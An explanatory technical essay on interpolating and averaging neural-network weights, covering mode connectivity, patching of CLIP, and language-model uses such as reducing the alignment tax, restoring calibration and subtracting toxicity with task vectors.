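Averaging weights is easiest to explain when fine-tuning has changed only the final linear layer. The mixed model's scores are then the same mixture of the two models' scores, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. Suppose both models compute the feature vector f = (2, 1) for an image. The original layer has weights (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", and gives scores of 2 and 1. The fine-tuned layer has weights (0, 1) and (1, 1), and gives 1 and 3. At α = 0.5 the averaged weights are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the scores are 1.5 and 2. Averaging the scores directly gives the same numbers. This doesn't generally hold for probabilities, because models compute them from the scores with a nonlinear function.

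Once fine-tuning changes earlier layers, as in PAINT and the full version of WiSE-FT, the average of two good networks can be useless.

### How averaging can destroy a network

Take two small networks with two inputs and two hidden units each. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network B is network A with its hidden units swapped:

| Network | Hidden unit h₁ | Hidden unit h₂ | Output |
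|---|---|---|---|
| A | relu(x₁) | relu(x₂) | h₁ − h₂ |
| B | relu(x₂) | relu(x₁) | −h₁ + h₂ |
| Average of A and B | relu(½x₁ + ½x₂) | relu(½x₁ + ½x₂) | 0·h₁ + 0·h₂ |

A and B both compute relu(x₁) − relu(x₂), so both output 2 for the input (3, 1). Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs 0 for every input. Unequal mixtures also give wrong outputs. At α = 0.25, the output for (3, 1) is 0.5 instead of 2.

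Swapping B's units back before averaging solves the problem here, but real networks have far more possible arrangements. A layer's n hidden units can be put in n! different orders without changing what the network computes, and with only ten units there are 3,628,800 orders. Nothing makes two separately trained networks end up with the same order.

### Linear mode connectivity

To measure how badly two networks mix, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined the error barrier between weights θ_a and θ_b,

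barrier = max_α E((1 − α)θ_a + αθ_b) − ½[E(θ_a) + E(θ_b)],

where E is the error rate and α runs from 0 to 1. The networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is about zero. In practice, Frankle and colleagues accepted anything below 2 percentage points. *Model Merging* (2026) uses the same idea with loss in place of error, so that a barrier of zero means no mixture has a higher loss than the average of the two ends.

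Starting two networks from the same random weights is not enough to make averaging work. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks that started from identical random weights and differed only in the order of the training images and the random alterations applied to them. A small network for MNIST had almost no barrier, but in all the larger networks, interpolating between the two copies raised the error to the level of random guessing. For ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 8% error on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that means a barrier of around 82 points.

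Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while before making the two copies. The barrier disappeared if the split came late enough, after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In ResNet-20 and one other network, they also gave the copies a full-length training run after the split. The results were indistinguishable, which suggests that the barrier didn't disappear just because late copies had less time to drift apart.

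Fine-tuning starts from a network long past this early stage, but trains it on different data. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested whether the result still holds. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network twice on the same new data (photographs, quick drawings or chest X-rays). They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, and some mixtures did slightly better than either. Pairs trained on the same data from random weights had clear barriers, even when both started from the same random weights.

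They also measured the straight-line distance between the weights, with clip art as a fourth kind of data:

| New data | Two fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned and original | Two models from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

Models that average well usually have weights that are close together, but distance doesn't fully explain when averaging works. On chest X-rays, the two models trained from random weights were only slightly farther apart than the fine-tuned ones, yet there was a barrier between them.

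Pretraining probably helps because the hidden units already have distinct roles, which fine-tuning adjusts without exchanging them. Neyshabur and colleagues' comparison of features on the X-rays fits this account. Their measure is 1 for matching features and near 0 for unrelated ones. In an early block of the network, two fine-tuned models scored 0.82, while two trained from random weights scored 0.01. The measure ignores the order of the units, so the networks trained from random weights differed by more than a reordering.

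They also followed the line between two fine-tuned models past both ends to find where the region of low error stops. For photographs, the error rate inside the region averaged 21.1%, and mixtures differed from that by no more than 0.4 points on average. The error rises beyond the edge of the region, which is a reason for caution with values of α above 1. Such values have failed in language models.

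Patching uses a different line, from the original model to a fine-tuned one. The original may be very poor at the new task, so the average error of the two ends is not a fair baseline for every mixture. Wortsman and colleagues instead checked whether

Acc((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≥ (1 − α)Acc(θ0) + αAcc(θ1),

and found that it held for CLIP at every α they tried, on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets. This condition rules out a collapse between the two models, but it does not explain why a mixture should keep most of the gain and avoid most of the damage.

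### A toy model of the trade-off

Two quadratic loss curves are enough to produce such a favourable trade-off. In a toy model with invented numbers, moving a fraction α of the way from θ0 to θ1 raises the loss on the supported task by 0.4α² and makes the loss on the patching task 2(1 − α)².

| α | Rise in supported loss | Patching loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
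| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Setting α to 0.5 causes a quarter of the damage to the supported task (0.1 out of 0.4) and brings three quarters of the gain on the patching task (1.5 out of 2). This happens because a parabola is nearly flat around its lowest point, so the first steps away from θ0 hardly affect the supported task and the last steps towards θ1 hardly improve the patching task.

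The best α depends on how much the damage matters. If both losses count equally, their sum is lowest at α = 2/(2 + 0.4), or about 0.83. If damage to the supported task counts ten times as much, the best value is 2/(2 + 4), or about 0.33.

In this model, θ0 minimizes the supported loss along the line, θ1 minimizes the patching loss, and both losses are parabolas along the whole line. Any smooth loss is close to a parabola near a minimum, but fine-tuning may move the weights too far for that to hold. The original weights may also not be at a minimum. If the supported loss rose by 0.2α + 0.2α² instead, moving all the way to θ1 would still raise it by 0.4, but moving to α = 0.5 would raise it by 0.15, or 37.5% of the total.

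Real mixtures can do better than the toy model. With CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on MNIST, moving a quarter of the way along the line brought 92% of the gain in accuracy, while the same move in the toy model brings 44% of the reduction in loss. The two measures differ because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so it can level off while the loss is still falling.

The toy model also cannot explain how a mixture beats both of the models it combines on the same test, as CLIP mixtures did on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. In the toy model, one of the two unmixed models always does best on each task.

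### Different errors and different features

One explanation for mixtures that beat both models is that the models make different mistakes. Suppose a sketch shows a cat. The original model scores "cat" 3 points above "dog", while the fine-tuned model scores "dog" 1 point above "cat". Averaging the scores leaves "cat" ahead by 1. On an ordinary photograph, the original model may be wrong by a small margin and the fine-tuned model right by a larger one. The average can then be right on both images even though each model is wrong on one.

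This predicts that averaging should help most when the models disagree and the more confident one is usually right. Wortsman and colleagues tested this on CLIP with only the final layer fine-tuned, where averaging weights is the same as averaging scores. Compared with two classifiers fine-tuned on different halves of ImageNet, the original and fine-tuned models more often disagreed while one of them was right. When the original and fine-tuned models disagreed and the averaged model matched one of them, it matched the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet and the original more often on four of the five shifted sets. The exception was ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

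The models need to differ enough to make different mistakes, but not so much that a barrier separates them. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same weights make similar mistakes, which may be why mixing them helped only slightly. Models trained from random weights differed more in their mistakes but could not be mixed.

A related explanation is that averaging combines the features that two networks rely on, such as a dog's shape or the texture of its fur. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, analysed a simplified one-layer model in which two networks use n features each, share m of them, and every feature fails independently with probability p. The averaged network uses both sets of features, and a larger set is less likely to fail all at once.

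The benefit depends on whether the two tasks can use each other's features. Lin and colleagues compared tasks with the same classes to tasks with no classes in common. The extra accuracy from averaging in the first case is

F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + m)) − F((1 − p)√n),

where F is a cumulative distribution function, which never decreases. With n = 20 and no shared features, the two arguments of F are about 6.3(1 − p) and 4.5(1 − p), so averaging helps more when the classes are the same. If all 20 features are shared, both arguments are 4.5(1 − p) and the advantage disappears.

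Lin and colleagues reasoned that different tasks have most in common in the early layers, so mixing those layers should help most. They tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 26-layer language model that they had fine-tuned to give answers people prefer. They mixed one third of the layers at a time with their weights from before this fine-tuning and left the rest fine-tuned. Mixing layers 1 to 8 improved both the ratings of the answers and the scores on older language tasks. Mixing the middle or last layers gave clearly different trade-offs. They found the same pattern for the early layers with two other training methods.

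The result fits the prediction, but it measures only performance and doesn't show which features the model uses. Mixing may instead have helped by partly undoing needless changes that fine-tuning had made to the early layers. Wang and colleagues found that shrinking the changes to CLIP's early layers removed most of the forgetting with almost no loss of performance on the new task, which is compatible with either explanation.

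### Features change almost linearly between fine-tuned models

The argument about different mistakes applies exactly only when fine-tuning changes the final layer alone. To extend it to whole networks, averaging weights would have to be nearly the same as averaging what the networks compute. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that this is often the case. If f_ℓ(θ) denotes the features at layer ℓ of a network with weights θ, Cross-Task Linearity means that

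f_ℓ((1 − α)θ_a + αθ_b) ≈ (1 − α)f_ℓ(θ_a) + αf_ℓ(θ_b)

at every layer and for every α from 0 to 1, where θ_a and θ_b come from the same pretrained model but may have learned different tasks.

They tested this in image classifiers of several designs and in T5, a language model. For each input, they compared the features of the mixed network with the mixture of the two networks' features. The two vectors had almost the same direction and similar lengths, even when the features of the unmixed networks were clearly different. They also fed the averaged features of two fine-tuned models into the later layers of the original CLIP. This combined model did well on both tasks, while the features of either fine-tuned model alone worked for only one task.

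If features mix this way up to the final layer, averaging weights should be about as accurate as averaging outputs. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the two accuracies rise and fall together across many groups of three models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Near-linearity explains why the mixture behaves like a combination of two models, and the combination is better than either model alone because the two make different mistakes.

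Pretraining again appears to be responsible. In ResNet-18, longer pretraining made the features more nearly linear, while the length of fine-tuning mattered little. The features were also more nearly linear when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, but similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

However, replacing a fine-tuned network with a strictly linear approximation around its original weights lowers its accuracy, so fine-tuning itself is not a linear process. Zhou and colleagues left a thorough study of large language models to later work.

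Most of their tests mix two fine-tuned models, whereas patching mixes a fine-tuned model with the original. In one experiment closer to patching, they moved the weights the same distance forwards and backwards along the line through θ0 and θ1, to α = 0.4 and α = −0.4, and found that the original model's features lay roughly halfway between those of the two resulting models.

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, address the line from original to fine-tuned directly. For a class c, they define the class vector κ_c as the average last-layer features of that class's images in the fine-tuned model minus the average in the original. If the features are linear along the line, then for an image x of class c,

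f(x; (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ακ_c.

This predicts a gradual change in each class. In CLIP ViT-B/32 on six tasks, accuracy on individual classes did rise smoothly with α, faster at the start than at the end. A small fully connected network and a ResNet-18 behaved similarly.

Kim and Do also used the vectors to edit ViT-B/16, which divides images into squares 16 pixels wide instead of the 32 in ViT-B/32. Reversing the vector of one MNIST digit cut accuracy on that digit from 99.9% to zero and left accuracy on the others at 99.7%, while a random vector had no effect. This supports the idea that each class has its own direction in the features, but it does not test whether features change linearly when the weights do.

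Their stronger claim, stated as a theorem, is that if a fine-tuned model is closer to the original than to another fine-tuned model, its features are more nearly linear on the line to the original than on the line to the other model. The proof does not establish this, because it compares only upper limits on the two deviations, and the deviation with the lower limit can still be the larger one. The numerical check uses an artificial quadratic loss instead of a real network. The distance condition can also fail, as it did for the chest X-ray models, which were 237 from the original and 200 from each other. The smooth accuracy curves are better evidence for patching than the theorem.

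### Fine-tuning that moves too far

The upper limit in that proof comes from Zhou and colleagues. For any single feature or score f, the difference between mixing the weights and mixing the results is at most

½α(1 − α)λ‖θ_a − θ_b‖²,

plus a smaller term when the weights stay close together. Here λ is an upper limit on the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of f changes with the weights.

The function f(θ) = θ², which has a single weight and a curvature of 2, shows where the formula comes from. Averaging the weights 1 and 1.2 gives f(1.1) = 1.21, while averaging f(1) and f(1.2) gives 1.22, a difference of 0.01. For weights of 1 and 3, the same two calculations give 4 and 5, a difference of 1. The weights in the second pair are ten times as far apart, and the difference between the two calculations is 100 times as large.

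This suggests that mixing will fail when fine-tuning moves the weights far or crosses a strongly curved region. Zhou and colleagues found that the measured differences correlated strongly with the bound. But because it is an upper bound, the real difference may be well below it, and a distant pair may still mix well.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They fine-tuned two kinds of image classifier at several learning rates. At small and medium rates, the fine-tuned models generally stayed connected to the original, but a large rate produced a barrier. If accuracy drops sharply between θ0 and θ1, fine-tuning again with a smaller learning rate may therefore help.

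### A connected model can keep the same fault

A smooth path between two models does not mean that fine-tuning has repaired the cause of an error. Lubana and colleagues studied this by adding a shortcut to CIFAR-10 pictures, a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position revealed the class. A network could then use either the object or the box to classify the pictures.

Two networks are mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the loss of both unaffected. Moving the box, for example, raises the loss of a network that relies on it but not of one that ignores it. No straight low-loss path connected networks of these two types. Reordering the hidden units did not help, although other researchers have used it to connect independently trained networks. Curved low-loss paths did exist, so the older finding that some path connects good solutions is little help in predicting whether their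 average will work.

From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks have no straight connection, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of units, they must rely on different features. They prove this for a simplified case with one hidden layer. In theory, though, networks that use different features can still have a straight connection.

For patching, the more worrying result is that fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in place. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on data in which 60% of the pictures had a box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method of their own that deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new weights. These are the accuracies in per cent:

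| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Barrier method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position for the class | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Correct box, but a random picture | 83.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did well on pictures without boxes but still relied on the box when there was one. Its answers matched the box 83.4% of the time even when the picture showed something else. The barrier method removed this reliance, and the match rate on random pictures fell to about the 10% expected from guessing.

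The method adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the loss on pictures with boxes towards a fixed high value at random points on the line back to the original weights. The other pulls together each class's average features with and without boxes. The repair was less complete on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 42.7% without the shortcut and 65.0% with it. A model repaired this way is poorly suited to interpolation, because the training deliberately makes the mixtures between it and the original bad.

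Interpolation can still reduce a model's reliance on some misleading cues. Ilharco and colleagues used it to make CLIP less likely to label an object with a word written beside it. Their training pictures contained wrong words, so relying on the words raised the loss. The clean pictures in the box experiment had no boxes, so the network could keep relying on boxes without raising the loss. No experiment has directly compared these two kinds of training data, but it may help to fine-tune on pictures where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and to test the interpolated model on such pictures too.

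## Can mixing weights correct a language model's behaviour?

A language model gets its abilities in stages. In pre-training it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. That gives it grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning, but a pre-trained model may well continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which is ordinary fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the expected reward of the language model's own answers,

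max_θ E_x E_{a∼π_θ(·|x)} [r(x, a)],

where x is a request, a is an answer drawn from the model with weights θ, and r(x, a) is its reward.

Post-training makes a language model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text, but it can also make the model lose some earlier abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. This is a kind of forgetting, and mixing old and new weights reduced forgetting in CLIP, so it might also work for language models. However, much of what an engineer wants to keep in an assistant, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, comes from the fine-tuning itself, so moving back towards the original weights risks losing that behaviour.

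### The size of the alignment tax

Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax in OpenLLaMA-3B. They tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used the result as the starting model, θ0. They then trained it to be helpful and harmless by rejection sampling. In each round, the language model writes several answers to each request, a reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on the picked answers. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

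The tax also appears in newer models, though its size varies. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no reward model. It trains on pairs of answers with the loss

−log σ(β[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ0(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ0(y_l|x))]),

where y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Harmlessness training lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, programming and mathematics from 76.9 to 71.4. The same training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average only from 81.5 to 80.0.

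Training on fewer preference pairs can avoid some of the loss of general ability before any weights are mixed. When Llama was trained on a random 5% of the pairs, it lost 1.1 points of general ability instead of 5.4. Its preference accuracy, which is how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, rose by 7.0 points, compared with 8.7 for full training. With a carefully chosen 5%, the loss was 0.9 points and the gain was 10.8. The selection avoids pairs in which the original model already strongly favours one answer, pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and pairs worded like the general tests. Kim and colleagues compared this method only with other ways of selecting data, so it is not clear whether training on all the pairs and then mixing the weights would do as well.

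### Averaging the weights before and after human feedback

Lin and colleagues tested averaging as a remedy for the alignment tax, comparing it with early stopping, penalties on the distance from θ0, and a penalty for giving different outputs from the original model. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added correction for each matrix, and a running average of the weights during training. Each method has a setting that trades reward against the older abilities, so each produces a curve of models. Plain interpolation between θ0 and θ1 gave a better curve than nearly all the other methods, with the averaged models usually keeping more of their older abilities for the same reward.

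Replaying old training data is the obvious alternative to averaging weights, and it could be tested on OpenLLaMA because the model's pre-training data is public. Even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, probably because the replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of the pre-training data.

Their experiments with thirds of the network had shown that mixing only the early layers improved both reward and older abilities. They therefore developed Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which divides the network into K groups of layers and gives each group its own coefficient. The engineer fixes the average coefficient α, and a search finds the division of it that earns the most reward:

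maximise the expected reward over α₁, ..., α_K, subject to (α₁ + ... + α_K)/K = α.

With K = 3 groups and an average of α = 0.4, for example, the search could choose coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. If the average were not fixed, the search could raise every coefficient towards 1 to increase reward, which would bring back the forgetting. Using separate coefficients gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than one shared α, for models trained by several RLHF methods. Using 6 or 9 groups instead of 3 gave slightly worse results, probably because more coefficients make it easier to overfit to the reward.

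The method also slightly improved Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other developers had trained with direct preference optimisation. Its win rate in a comparison judged by GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. On a second model, Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which they found to reduce the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In their formula, α is the share of the weights after RLHF, so four fifths of the mixture would be pre-RLHF weights. That is surprising for a model that loses no reward, so 0.8 is also worth testing for anyone following the recommendation.

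### Post-training makes models overconfident

Accuracy and reward leave out another cost of post-training. In Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, the abilities under study include calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin,

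ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, then answers 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A low ECE does not mean that a model knows much. One that guesses among ten options with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

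Hu and colleagues compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of open models from three families: Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
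| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy changed by a few points in either direction, but calibration got much worse in every model because confidence was inflated. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy.

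### Mixtures that beat both of the models they combine

To undo this damage, Hu and colleagues mixed each post-trained model (θ1) with its pre-trained version (θ0). Their line is longer than the one Lin and colleagues studied, where θ0 had already been through instruction tuning. They mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

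θ = [sin((1 − α)Ω)/sin Ω] θ0 + [sin(αΩ)/sin Ω] θ1,

where Ω is the angle between θ0 and θ1. The purpose is to preserve length. Halfway between two vectors of equal length at right angles, a straight line passes through a point only 71% as long, while the arc keeps the full length. At small angles the two methods hardly differ. With Ω at one degree, about what fine-tuning produces in CLIP, both coefficients at α = 0.5 are 0.50002. The equal mixtures of Gemma-3-12B were also nearly identical, with 44.07% on MMLU-Pro for the arc and 44.04% for the line.

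The table shows Gemma-3-12B's scores at points along the arc. IFEval measures how often a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count, and MATH here includes only the hardest level of a set of competition problems. ToxiGen is a safety score, so higher is better.

| α | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
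| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, every mixture from α = 0.1 to 0.7 was more accurate than both the pre-trained and the post-trained model. For Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-7B, all nine mixtures were more accurate than both. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of α. The equal mixture of Gemma-3-12B also had half the calibration error of the post-trained model.

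However, that mixture loses 30 points on IFEval and 13 on MATH. The gains are on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to favour the right option. To improve calibration and keep the assistant following instructions, an engineer would have to stay near α = 0.9, where the ECE of 0.43 is better than 0.53 but still very high.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the same conflict more sharply. BBH is a collection of 23 hard reasoning tasks:

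| α | BBH | ECE on BBH | GPQA | ECE on GPQA | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.5 | 0.03 | 31.5 | 0.06 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 | 0.04 | 31.1 | 0.08 | 23.7 | 11.5 |
| 0.7 | 50.5 | 0.06 | 33.0 | 0.07 | 28.8 | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | 51.0 | 0.07 | 32.4 | 0.08 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 50.7 | 0.20 | 29.1 | 0.32 | 73.0 | 19.9 |

At α = 0.9, the mixture slightly beats both models on BBH and has about a third of the post-trained model's calibration error. At α = 0.7, it leads on GPQA by 1.5 points, though GPQA has only a few hundred distinct questions, so chance could explain that lead. But lowering α from 1 to 0.9 cuts the IFEval score nearly in half, from 73.0 to 39.2. This abrupt drop is hard to reconcile with the near-linear features that researchers found in fine-tuned image classifiers, and it means an engineer cannot assume that a small reduction in α will have a small effect.

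Hu and colleagues conclude that mixing works better in larger models. In the Gemma family, the best mixture beat the post-trained model on MMLU-Pro by less than one point at 4B and by more than four at 12B and 27B. In Qwen, however, the largest gain was 5.1 points in the 3B model, compared with 2.8 in the 7B model. The best α was 0.4 to 0.5 in the larger Gemma models and 0.7 to 0.9 in Qwen.

Post-trained models tend to give the same few answers to open-ended prompts. Mixing made Gemma-3-12B's answers more varied while keeping them useful. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people, and a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer cannot predict the spread in a divided group. The best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the post-trained model and 7.7 for the pre-trained one.

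Raising α above 1, which moves the weights past those of the post-trained model, does not improve the model's abilities. In Gemma-3-12B, the IFEval score fell from 77.1 at α = 1 to 75.4 at 1.1, 58.8 at 1.5 and 10.3 at 2. The MATH score fell from 55.8 to 0.6 over the same range, and the calibration error kept rising.

If calibration is the only problem, an older method called temperature scaling can fix it. It divides all of a model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer ranks first. Hu and colleagues object that it cannot improve accuracy or the variety of outputs, and that it needs labelled examples for each task. But preserving the ranking is also an advantage for an assistant, since some of the mixtures lost much of their ability to follow instructions.

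### When fine-tuning produced the behaviour worth keeping

The greatest danger of moving back towards a pre-trained model is a loss of safety, as the ToxiGen column shows. Post-training doubled Gemma-3-12B's safety score from 43.2 to 86.4, but undoing a tenth of the change in weights removed about two thirds of that improvement. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at α = 0.9, which is below the pre-trained model's 60.3.

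Gemma's score stays close to 43.2 from α = 0 to 0.5. This may be the floor of the test, in which case the scores cannot show whether the equal mixture is safer than the pre-trained model. Hu and colleagues also tested for hazardous knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computer systems. This knowledge changed little, with Gemma scoring between 56.2 and 58.8 at every α.

They argue that mixing creates no new risk, because the pre-trained models are already public and no mixture is less safe than they are. Their results don't quite support the second claim. All nine Qwen mixtures scored one to three points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, and several also scored higher on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, but they show that the pre-trained model does not set a guaranteed minimum level of safety. For someone who already runs the post-trained model and is considering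 replacing it with a mixture, the relevant comparison is between those two, a change from 86.4 to 58.2.

When Ilharco's team patched CLIP on handwritten digits, nearly all the gain came in the first quarter of the way from the old weights to the new ones, whereas about 65% of the gain in Gemma's safety score came in the last tenth. Interpolation suits a correction whose benefit comes early and whose damage comes late, but that order isn't guaranteed. An engineer has to measure both along the line between the old and new weights, including any effect on the refusals and instruction following that post-training added.

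The choice of models to mix also matters. Mixing in the pre-trained model is a poor choice if the aim is to keep an assistant safe. But when a safe assistant is fine-tuned for a new task, θ0 is the safe assistant's weights, and moving back towards them may restore safety.

### Subtracting an unwanted behaviour

Weight arithmetic can also try to remove a behaviour by moving away from it. In Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, the basic quantity is the task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

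τ = θ1 − θ0.

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting a multiple of it gives

θ = θ0 − λτ,

which is the interpolation formula with α = −λ. To make a model less toxic, an engineer deliberately trains a copy to be more toxic, records how the weights moved, and moves the original weights the opposite way.

The experiment used GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. The training data were internet comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each edited model generated 1,000 texts, and a classifier counted the toxic ones. The measure of fluency was perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each word, so a value of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely words.

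| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise the loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction cut the number of toxic texts from about 48 to 8 in 1,000 and made the model only slightly less fluent. Fine-tuning on clean comments left more toxic text and reduced fluency more. Training directly against toxic text removed it completely, but the model could no longer write coherently. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Ilharco and colleagues found a similar result in CLIP ViT-L/14, where subtraction lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%.

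Subtraction was less reliable on a later and larger model, LLaMA2-7B. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) report that plain subtraction lowered the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4 to 17.3, but on ToxiGen only from 79.1 to 73.1 (they use ToxiGen to measure toxicity, so lower is better). It also lowered the average score on four tests of reasoning and knowledge from 35.9 to 31.5, with the largest drop on BBH, from 39.0 to 30.1.

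Their explanation is that training on toxic text also changes how a model handles ordinary English, so subtracting the whole task vector reverses those changes too. They therefore split each task vector into a part it shares with other task vectors and a part of its own. For each weight matrix, they take the left singular vectors of the change as the columns of a matrix U. These columns span the output directions that the change affects, and P = UUᵀ projects onto them. For two task vectors, the eigenvalues of P₁P₂ are the squared cosines of the angles between their sets of directions. An eigenvalue of 1 means that both share a direction, and 0 means no overlap.

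Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, which allows angles of up to about 23 degrees. They remove the shared directions from the toxic vector and subtract only the rest. For example, if fine-tuning had moved two weights by (3, 4) and the first direction were shared with harmless tasks, they would subtract a multiple of (0, 4).

Using seven other models, fine-tuned on material such as physics texts and instructions, lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1 and the RealToxicityPrompts score to 5.9. The average on the four other tests stayed between 34.2 and 34.7, close to the original 35.9. Using more models to identify the shared directions reduced the damage, but subtracting too much still caused it. The method is less convenient than the original recipe because it requires other suitable models with the same starting weights. The experiment covers one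 model from 2023, so it shows that plain subtraction can fail, but not how often it does in current models.

### Recovering safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a safe assistant for a new task can weaken its refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. (Some narrow training has a more drastic effect, emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects.) The usual defence is to add examples of safe behaviour to the training data, but developers rarely publish the examples they used. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested whether mixing the original assistant's weights with the fine-tuned model's could preserve safety without such examples.

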